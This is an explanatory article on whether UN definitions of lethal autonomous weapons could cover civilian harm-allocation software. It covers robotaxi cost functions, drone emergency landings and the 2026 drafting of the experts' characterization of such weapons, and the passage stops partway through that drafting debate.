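# Civilian harm-allocation software and the definition of autonomous weapons

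## The question and the negotiations behind it

Some civilian machines run software that helps determine who gets hurt. A driverless car that can no longer avoid a crash may still have a choice of what to hit, and a delivery drone with a dying battery has to come down somewhere. Harm-allocation software is any program whose choices change how physical risk is distributed among people, whether or not its makers call it that. While engineers were bringing such machines onto the streets, governments were holding talks at the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Both kinds of machine sense their surroundings, classify what they detect and act on the result without a person making the decision at that moment. A definition of LAWS might therefore also cover some of the cars and drones.

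The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had co-written a 2008 study of military robots for the US Office of Naval Research, drew the comparison early. In December 2013 he lectured at Stanford Law School on why the drone wars matter for automated cars. In a February 2014 lecture and a WIRED article that May, he said that programming a car to hit one kind of object rather than another was like writing a targeting algorithm. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) gives Lin's argument at greater length. Some crashes are unavoidable, so a driverless car needs a policy for crashing as well as for avoiding crashes. A manufacturer that puts its own passengers first should have the car hit the lighter of two vehicles, such as a motorcycle rather than a truck. One that puts everyone else first should have it hit the heavier vehicle, or the model with the better safety record, because the people inside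 are more likely to survive. Under either policy, someone has decided in advance what kind of thing the car will hit, and Lin wrote that this "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". He immediately added that the resemblance was only "somewhat related to the military sense of selecting targets".

Lin was troubled that the burden falls on people who did nothing to deserve it. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, the one wearing a helmet is more likely to survive, so a car designed to minimise harm swerves towards the rider who took precautions. He was also troubled by how early the decision is made. A driver who swerves in panic has had a second or so to think, but a programmer sets the rule a year or more before the crash, without time pressure. Lin suggested that a resulting death could therefore look like premeditated homicide or gross negligence. He noted that activists were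 already campaigning against military robots, partly on the ground that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, and warned carmakers that they might face the same backlash.

All of this is ethics, and a likeness between two programs does not put them in the same legal category. Whether this machine is a weapon in law depends on the wording of treaties and definitions, and if it is one, it would fall under rules about which weapons states may develop and use. Whether it raises the same moral problem as an autonomous weapon depends on what is wrong, if anything, with leaving a choice about someone's life to a program. A machine can be a weapon without raising that problem, or raise it without being a weapon. For example, an ordinary artillery shell is a weapon that makes no choices, while a robotaxi, which is a car, might choose between two pedestrians.

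The legal question is whether a civilian machine that runs harm-allocation software falls under the definitions of autonomous weapons being negotiated at the UN, especially the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that government experts agreed on in September 2026. The moral question has some bearing on the legal one, because if civilian machines and autonomous weapons raise the same moral problem, a definition that excludes the civilian machines needs a reason to do so.

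Five machines, running from the plainly civilian to the plainly warlike, give the question something to work on:

- A robotaxi, which is a driverless car for paying passengers, may have to choose between two dangerous manoeuvres.
- A delivery drone picks its own emergency landing spot when something fails in flight, and so picks what or whom it might come down on.
- An unarmed patrol robot moves around a car park or shopping centre, watches people and alerts a guard; it has nothing to hurt anyone with except its own bulk.
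- A patrol robot of the same type carries an electroshock weapon, a device that disables a person with an electric current.
- A consumer drone has left the shop as a camera platform, and its new owner has added explosives and software that tracks a moving person or vehicle.

The robotaxi and the delivery drone distribute risk as a by-product of carrying passengers and goods, whereas the electroshock robot exists at least partly to use force on people. The consumer drone is hard to classify for a different reason, since most of its hardware is unchanged since its owner bought it.

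### The law of war and the weapons convention

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols and a body of customary rules. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct force only at the former. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. IHL also forbids weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, or that cause needless suffering.

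All these duties presuppose an armed conflict, whether between states or within one. Traffic law, product liability and criminal law cover a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian in a city at peace, and domestic law and human rights law cover a guard who stuns a trespasser. Much of civilian life therefore falls outside the UN talks, however autonomous weapons are defined. Some still falls within them, because states develop, buy and review weapons in peacetime and civilian drones are used in wars.

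The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, adds to IHL's general rules by banning or restricting particular kinds of arms. The convention is mostly a framework, and its working rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot find, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each state chooses which protocols to join. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol.

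According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the CCW has 128 parties and can act only if all of them agree. Any one government can therefore block a decision. A serious argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that own the weapons in the negotiations, since a treaty without them would bind mainly the countries that had least to give up. Governments that tired of the rule negotiated separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either one.

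### From the first meetings to the September 2026 report

In 2013 the parties gave their chairperson a mandate to call an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also decides by consensus.

Its best-known early product is a list of eleven guiding principles from 2019. They affirm that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including any future LAWS, and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another principle protects the peaceful uses of such technologies, which measures taken under the CCW should neither hold back nor put out of reach. The parties therefore meant early on to leave civilian machines alone, but the principle includes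 no test for which machines count as civilian.

The 2023 mandate that produced the current text required the GGE to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", but left the type of instrument open. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva, calls this a "carefully crafted formula". Because an instrument might be a treaty or a political declaration, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could work on the same draft.

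The GGE on LAWS held thirty days of formal meetings, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. From the second session of 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", which the chair revised during the talks. Agreement on any part was provisional, and the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that there is no consensus on anything until there is consensus on everything. Meanwhile, support for moving on to treaty negotiations grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the March 2026 session the number was more than 70, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

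The characterization of LAWS, paragraph 25 of the final report, was still unsettled when the last session opened on 31 August 2026. The document list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) includes new suggestions from the chair on that paragraph, dated the same day. A revised draft of the whole report followed on 3 September, and the group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September.

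Besides the characterization, the report contains agreed passages on how IHL applies, human judgement and control, reducing risks over a weapon's life cycle, and responsibility. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting a week later as a monumental result, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Both descriptions can be true, because any participant could have vetoed the text.

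The GGE recommended that the parties endorse the agreed elements at their next Review Conference "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that they decide there, again by consensus, how the work should continue. Some of the press overstated this outcome. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the agreement as a breakthrough, though it also described the text as non-binding.

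### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gave nearly the same figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although the legal news service Jurist describes those 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The main proposal set a deadline of 2028, and about a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline.

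The two camps agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms. The treaty camp replied, in Jurist's summary, that the existing laws of war were not designed with automated targeting decisions in mind. Both positions have some merit. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful. But the general rules require judgements about excessive harm and feasible precautions, and they do not specify how much of that judgement a commander may delegate to a program in advance.

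*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's proposal shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, but he gives a specific sequence of drafts. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had been offered as a replacement for "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and few people present seemed to know what that was. It became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that the parties would negotiate an instrument "including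 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the verb "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

The parties were left with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to do this, and only afterwards will the parties decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary instrument.

The verb "elaborate" was mostly a defeat for the treaty camp. The parties had already used it in 2021, when they asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces. The object of the work has become slightly firmer with each mandate, from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. The Swiss president of the conference called the deal a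 significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a statement of November 2026, regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote suggests how much the consensus rule matters, because the Assembly decides by majority and opponents could not block the resolution. But Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding, and voting for one commits a government to much less than joining a treaty would. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as earlier coalitions did with mines and cluster munitions.

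The September characterization remains a working description with no legal force of its own because of the November outcome. A state breaks no rule merely by building a machine that matches paragraph 25, and machines outside the paragraph are still subject to IHL, which covers every weapon used in an armed conflict, autonomous or not. The wording may also change, because the GGE recommended it without prejudice to later talks and any party can hold out for different words in 2027 or 2028. The description still deserves close reading because the governments that resisted a treaty let it through, and the people who draft the instrument will probably start from it.

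## How civilian software decides who bears a risk

Whether any definition of a weapon could cover a robotaxi depends partly on what the robotaxi's software computes. Software can shift risk from one person to another without containing any rule about people, and it does so on ordinary journeys without a crash. A programmer could also write the kind of rule that popular accounts describe, in which the car ranks two pedestrians and hits the lower-ranked one.

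The most direct form of harm allocation is an explicit rule about victims, such as sparing children before adults or, in one of Lin's examples, hitting the heavier of two vehicles. Many planning programs instead use a cost function, a formula that scores each available manoeuvre for danger, delay and discomfort, and the car carries out the one with the lowest score. The weights in the formula determine how much the car will endanger its passenger to protect a cyclist, even though nobody has written a rule about whom to hit.

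The remaining form is a side effect of ordinary design. A car that keeps well clear of lorries on its left drives closer to the cyclists on its right. One that brakes hard only when an obstacle is nearly certain gives its passengers a smoother ride but brakes later for a pedestrian it has not clearly detected. Researchers at IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, make the general point that routine decisions about braking and following distance already expose some road users to more risk than others.

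Uneven detection also affects who bears a risk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, traces unequal treatment to three parts of the system. Sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Developers who test only a detector's average performance, without separate results for skin tone or body size, will not notice that it does worse for some people. Hölzer argues in general terms and gives no measurements, so he does not establish how large these gaps are in cars now on the road. He says some of the gaps have physical causes that engineers can reduce but not remove.

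### Expected harm

Engineers usually express such trade-offs as expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Severity runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1, for the worst possible injury.

Suppose a robotaxi cannot stop in time and has two possible manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a severity of 0.8 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the passenger. Manoeuvre B has a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist, with a severity of 0.9, and a 20% chance of injuring the passenger, with a severity of 0.3.

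| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Passenger | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.105 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A car programmed to minimise total harm takes A, where the total is 0.09, compared with 0.105 for B. A car programmed to minimise the highest risk to any one person takes B, because the passenger's 0.06 is lower than the pedestrian's 0.08. If the manufacturer counts only the passenger, the car takes A, and if it counts only the people outside, the car takes B. Minimising total harm and protecting only the passenger therefore lead to the same manoeuvre here, so a bystander could not tell which of those two rules the manufacturer had chosen.

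All these numbers are probabilities. Manoeuvre A has a 90% chance of hurting nobody. Whether shifting risk in this way amounts to selecting a target is a separate question.

The same example shows how a detection error can change who bears the risk. If the software is slow to recognise this pedestrian and puts the chance of a collision at 5% when it is really 10%, the pedestrian's estimated risk falls to 0.04. The car programmed to protect the worst-off person then switches from B to A, towards the pedestrian whose danger it has underestimated. This happens even though nobody wrote a rule against that pedestrian and the cost function worked as its programmers intended.

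### A planner that spreads risk on purpose

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) is the best-known attempt to build fairness into such a formula. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and its code is open source.

Their planner generates many possible paths for the next moments of driving and calculates the risk of each path for every road user nearby. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps only those in the highest level that contains any. From these it picks the path with the lowest cost, drives it for one time step, and repeats the process.

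For the probabilities, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go, as a spread of positions around a most likely path. The severity estimate starts from the change in speed that a crash would force on each party. For party A in a collision with party B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

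The square root is the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 95% of that speed and the car's by about 5%. A second formula converts the change in speed into a severity between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and reflect how often people in comparable crashes suffered serious injuries or worse. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the model separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life, and declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

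Five principles then guide the choice of path. One sets a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path that exceeds this limit only if it has no better option, so it might stay behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would be too risky. The other four principles go into the cost function.

The Bayes principle, named after the theory of decisions under uncertainty, minimises average risk across all road users. In the worked example, which counts three people, the average risk is 0.030 for A and 0.035 for B, so this principle selects A. The equality principle selects B because it minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which is 0.053 for A and 0.040 for B.

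The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm that could befall anyone, however unlikely it is. Unlike minimising the worst individual risk, it compares only severities, 0.8 for the pedestrian and 0.9 for the cyclist, so it favours A. That steers the car towards the pedestrian, who carries the highest risk in the example, even though the principle is meant to protect the worst-off.

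Because maximin ignores probability, it produces far larger numbers than the other two principles, and the formula shrinks them by raising them to a power that the programmer sets. If the three principles have equal weight and the exponent is 1, the car chooses A, which has the lower score (0.88 against 0.98). With an exponent of 50, it chooses B by a narrow margin, so a setting that looks like a technical detail can change which person the car endangers.

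The responsibility principle is the most contentious of the four. It gives less weight to risks faced by people who helped create the danger. The discount may apply to a pedestrian who crosses illegally, and to the occupants of heavy vehicles, which bring more danger into traffic. It can never reach 100%, since the software would then ignore that person's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software cannot judge blame very finely, since it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

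They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous, with roads from the United States, Europe and China. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one did, with clearly lower risks for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more than their share of the risk, because any collision hurts them more.

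The simulated accidents mostly showed the same pattern, although total harm to everyone outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. They gave the principles equal weights only for illustration, and said that the real weights and the risk ceiling should come from a social consensus. The test shows that engineers can shift risk away from vulnerable people with a small increase in the passenger's risk, but it does not establish how much risk they should shift.

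A later paper, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), kept the planner's approach and worked on the network that predicts other people's movements. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticized the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), critics object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that some of them can conflict. Principles do conflict in the worked example.

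Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the earlier planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. Two road users may face quite different risks from the same encounter, because one may be hurt far more badly or may not have seen the other coming. They ran 683 scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. The averaging car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the self-interested one and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic car produced the most total risk because it exposed itself so much. Here too the simulated traffic did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's next move. Still, two teams using different methods found that passengers lose little safety when the car takes other people's safety into account.

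### What the public prefers

An explicit rule about victims would need somebody to choose it, and the largest attempt to find out what the public would choose is the Moral Machine, an online game that ran in ten languages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (published in 2018), showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and asked them to choose between two outcomes. Each session had 13 such accidents. The scenarios varied nine factors:

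- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers
- fit or unfit people
- high or low social status

The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, averaged over all other factors. Preferences varied by region. Players in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young much less strongly, and those in a largely Latin American cluster favoured them more.

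The players were self-selected, so they are not a cross-section of humanity. More basically, the game gave them no way to say that a victim's age or status should not matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Those who had to choose between victims gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's players, and 87.7% saved women over men. Another group could also choose to treat both sides equally, and 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. In a later study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car whose decisions depended only on the situation, such as the number of people in danger, to one whose decisions also depended on who those people were.

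Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had biased the result. The first two options were described as killing one group to save another, while the third was described only as treating lives equally. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral third option, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had used sliders to set how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. These answers still showed preferences for the young, for more lives and for lawful pedestrians, but no longer for high-status people.

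The dispute has since narrowed, mainly to age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an instruction to treat people equally doesn't tell a car where to go. They therefore offered 102 people concrete impartial rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 73.5% when they differed in social status, but only 41.2% when one was a child and the other elderly. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the gap between gender and age is too wide to be due to chance.

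Researchers disagree even about the preference for saving more lives. Paulo and Kirchmair wrote in a book that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's research still wanted to save the larger group when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer thinks they misread the supplementary data and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. His reading is hard to reconcile with the original article, where Bigman and Gray report that the results of their two studies differed substantially only on lawfulness. Awad and colleagues read the survey as showing that people preferred equal treatment except when the number of lives differed.

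Much of this is remote from real cars. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. An explicit rule about such traits would therefore need technology that does not yet exist. He argues that cars should brake by default rather than swerve, which is close to the rule that the 102 participants liked best.

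### German law and the United Nations driving rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in regulating the choice of who bears a risk. A federal ethics commission published rules for automated driving in 2017. As Awad and colleagues describe them, rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, and rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

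Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The resulting section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car must choose between harms, the system must consider the importance of what each option would damage and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers a human life, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

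The section rules out most explicit rules about victims but gives much less guidance on cost functions. Minimising total risk and minimising the worst individual risk both seem compatible with it, since both use only how likely the car is to hurt each person and how badly. But an old person is more likely to die from a given blow than a young one, so a more accurate estimate of severity would use age, and the software would then weight lives by a personal characteristic. Geisslinger's team avoided this problem by using a cruder estimate.

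International rules take a different approach. On 24 June 2026, ten weeks before the weapons experts adopted their report, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global regulations for driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and must run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the tests behind the safety case: simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and report on them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of a framework that will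 need continued refinement.

These duties mostly concern the vehicle's overall safety, and two vehicles with the same overall record can distribute harm very differently. Hölzer warns that a system tuned to reduce total crashes could shift danger from the people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists. A regulator would have to look at injuries group by group to notice the shift.

### Drones and the people underneath

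Aviation authorities began asking who bears the risk before carmakers did, because a falling aircraft endangers people who never agreed to the flight. For drones, European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by an international group of aviation authorities.

The operator first works out a ground risk class, which rises with the size and speed of the drone and the number of people beneath it. Measures such as a parachute or a route that avoids busy places can lower the class. The operator then combines this class with a rating for the risk of hitting other aircraft to get one of six assurance levels. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the drone, its crew and its procedures are reliable. The operator must also leave a buffer around the flight area in case the drone strays. As a basic rule, the buffer must be at least as wide as the height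 at which the drone flies.

SORA counts people without regard to who they are, but it still allocates risk among them. An operator who wants a lower risk class will route flights over fields, rivers and industrial estates. The few people who live or work there will then have more drones overhead, while a larger number of people elsewhere will have fewer.

Other rules limit severity. A 2 kg drone falling at 20 metres per second carries 400 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed). A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces that to 25 joules. One European class of consumer drone must either weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head on impact. American rules for small drones flown over people set two injury limits, equivalent to a blow from a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds (about 15 or 34 joules).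 Such limits protect whoever is underneath and reduce the harm that the drone's software can allocate.

The drone chooses its landing site last. In a simple system, the operator loads a list of emergency sites before take-off, and the failing drone heads for the nearest one it can reach. A more elaborate drone uses a downward-facing camera to identify roofs, roads, grass and people, and looks for a flat, empty patch within range.

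The emptiest landing site is not always the safest, because the drone may fail to reach it. Suppose a drone can land immediately in a quiet street, with a 2% chance of hitting someone, or try to reach an empty field further away. It has a 10% chance of falling short of the field and coming down in a crowded market, where it would hit someone 30% of the time. Trying for the field therefore carries a 3% chance of hitting a person (0.10 × 0.3), so the street is the better choice if the injuries would be similar. Choosing it moves the risk from the shoppers in the market to the people in the street. A robotaxi makes the same calculation when it chooses a manoeuvre.

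### What companies disclose

Companies publish more about what their vehicles do than about how the software makes decisions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash rates per million miles, with separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and compares them with estimates for human drivers. The American road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but a company can ask it to withhold details from the public as confidential business information.

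Crash statistics are the right evidence for whether a vehicle is safer than a human driver, but they reveal little about how its software allocates risk. If injuries to passengers fell faster than injuries to cyclists, the cause might be the cost function, late detection of bicycles, or the streets where the cars operate. As the worked example showed, a selfish rule and an impartial one can also produce the same manoeuvre. To tell which rule a car follows, an outsider would need the cost function's weights, detection results for different groups of people, and a record of the manoeuvres that the car considered and rejected.

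No one outside the companies knows how often a car faces a real dilemma, in which every available manoeuvre endangers someone. Awad and colleagues call the frequency extremely hard to estimate, even for human drivers. Drivers who die cannot report whether they had a choice, and survivors may not have realised they had one. They argue that the number matters little because society should agree in advance on what a car should do, however rare the case. That is a fair reason to settle on a rule, but a weak one for giving dilemmas so much attention. A car's cost function operates throughout every trip, even if the car never meets a dilemma, and small differences in following distance across millions of trips could well injure more people than the choices made in a few dilemmas.

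The question could in principle be easier to answer for driverless cars than for people, since the cars record what their sensors detected and what they did. But these records may explain less than they used to, because developers such as Tesla and Wayve now train neural networks that turn camera images into driving decisions with few hand-written steps in between. There may be no line of code in which anyone weighed the passenger's safety against the cyclist's. The network has still learned to trade one against the other, and the manufacturer would have to test it in thousands of simulated near-crashes to find out at what rate.

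## What the 2026 United Nations text counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system

Paragraph 25 of the experts' report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is one long sentence followed by three lettered subparagraphs. The international lawyer Aurel Sari reproduces the sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to it, a lethal autonomous weapon system:

- consists of "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together"
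- "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target"
- can do this "in a way that results in loss of life"
- works "without intervention by a human being operating the system"

A machine has to meet all four conditions to count. The paragraph does not cover an unarmed machine that picks out and follows people, however sophisticated its software is. The sentence does not define "weapon", which matters a good deal for cars and drones.

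The "technological components" include sensors, processors, software and radio links, and they need not be in the same housing. A radar on a lorry, a program on a distant server and a missile launcher could together form one system.

In ordinary usage, a system identifies a target when it recognises a match for what it is looking for, selects it when it picks that match to act against, and engages it when it acts, usually by firing. A system must be able to do all three to count as a LAWS. France's delegate told the group that the paragraph excludes systems that are autonomous in only one part of the process. A radar that finds aircraft but leaves the firing to its crew is therefore not a LAWS.

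The last condition concerns intervention by the people who operate the system. An engineer who wrote the targeting software years earlier does not count as having intervened, and neither does a soldier who only switched the machine on.

### Targets set in advance

A government could argue that a human chose the target of any programmed weapon, because someone has always specified what the machine should look for. Subparagraph A deals with this problem.

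The wording on the table in the last week closed off most of that argument. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning session on 31 August, a system stays within the characterization even if a human being "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets". Someone who programs a munition to attack anything with the heat signature of a tank has set a target profile, and the munition still counts. (These transcripts come from speech recognition and are not official records. In one of them "lethal force" turns several times into "little force".)

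The paragraph makes an exception for systems when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, themselves. A simple example is a missile that a pilot has locked onto one particular ship. Brazil's delegate understood the exception as a way to leave out "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch and which armies have long had.

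The ICRC and Pakistan wanted the exception tied to individual targets, because they thought "group" could be read too broadly. The ICRC warned that a government could treat "tanks" as a group and so exempt a weapon that chose for itself which tank to hit. Pakistan made the point more sharply, arguing that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, so a loose reading of the exception would cancel the rule about programmed targets and the paragraph would cover very little.

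In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets" but explained it before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if the attackers name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to strike. On that reading, the ICRC's tank-hunting weapon is a LAWS.

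Delegates also argued about timing. Brazil pointed out that a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack, might search for a specific target for hours or days while the circumstances that justified the attack changed. That afternoon In den Bosch offered to limit the exception to cases where people also determined "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Singapore and India replied that nobody can fix the exact moment when even an ordinary missile will hit, and Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances". The question was still open at the end of the session (United Nations, 2026). In den Bosch's explanation on 4 September covered only who determined the targets, not timing.

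### From "can" to "capable of"

The opening sentence is short, but it changed noticeably in the last three months of drafting. The December 2025 wording comes from the GGE on LAWS draft. South Africa's delegate read the June wording aloud on 31 August while proposing an addition.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | Afternoon of 31 August | Adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts are linked | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated" components | components that "operate together" | components "operating together" |
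| Ability | "can identify" | "can identify" | "to identify" | "is capable of identifying" |
| Lethality | not in the opening sentence | not in the opening sentence | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The absent human | "a human operator" | "a human" operating the system | "a human being" operating the system | "a human being" operating the system |

The second row matters most for civilian machines. India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", though its delegate said this was not a red line. In the morning, China asked for a statement that LAWS are designed to kill people and able to do so. In the afternoon, it proposed limiting the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons".

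China argued that a rule about lethal weapons should not cover devices whose main function is something else. Some military devices, for example, exist to mark or illuminate targets but could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. Much the same reasoning applies to a robotaxi, which can kill a pedestrian but is not built to do so.

Ireland said that "designed to" would open a loophole. Switzerland explained that the wording would shift attention from what a system can do to the purpose its makers state. A government could then avoid the definition by describing a weapon as a surveillance drone with a defensive function. Mexico also objected that a reference to design would exclude a range of systems.

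The CCW's existing protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. White phosphorus causes severe burns, but armies also use it to make smoke, and governments have argued that shells designed for smoke fall outside the protocol. India's delegate acknowledged that the protocol's wording had led to disputes, but argued that plain "designed to" was different. In den Bosch was unpersuaded and said that a protocol with such language was not his favorite.

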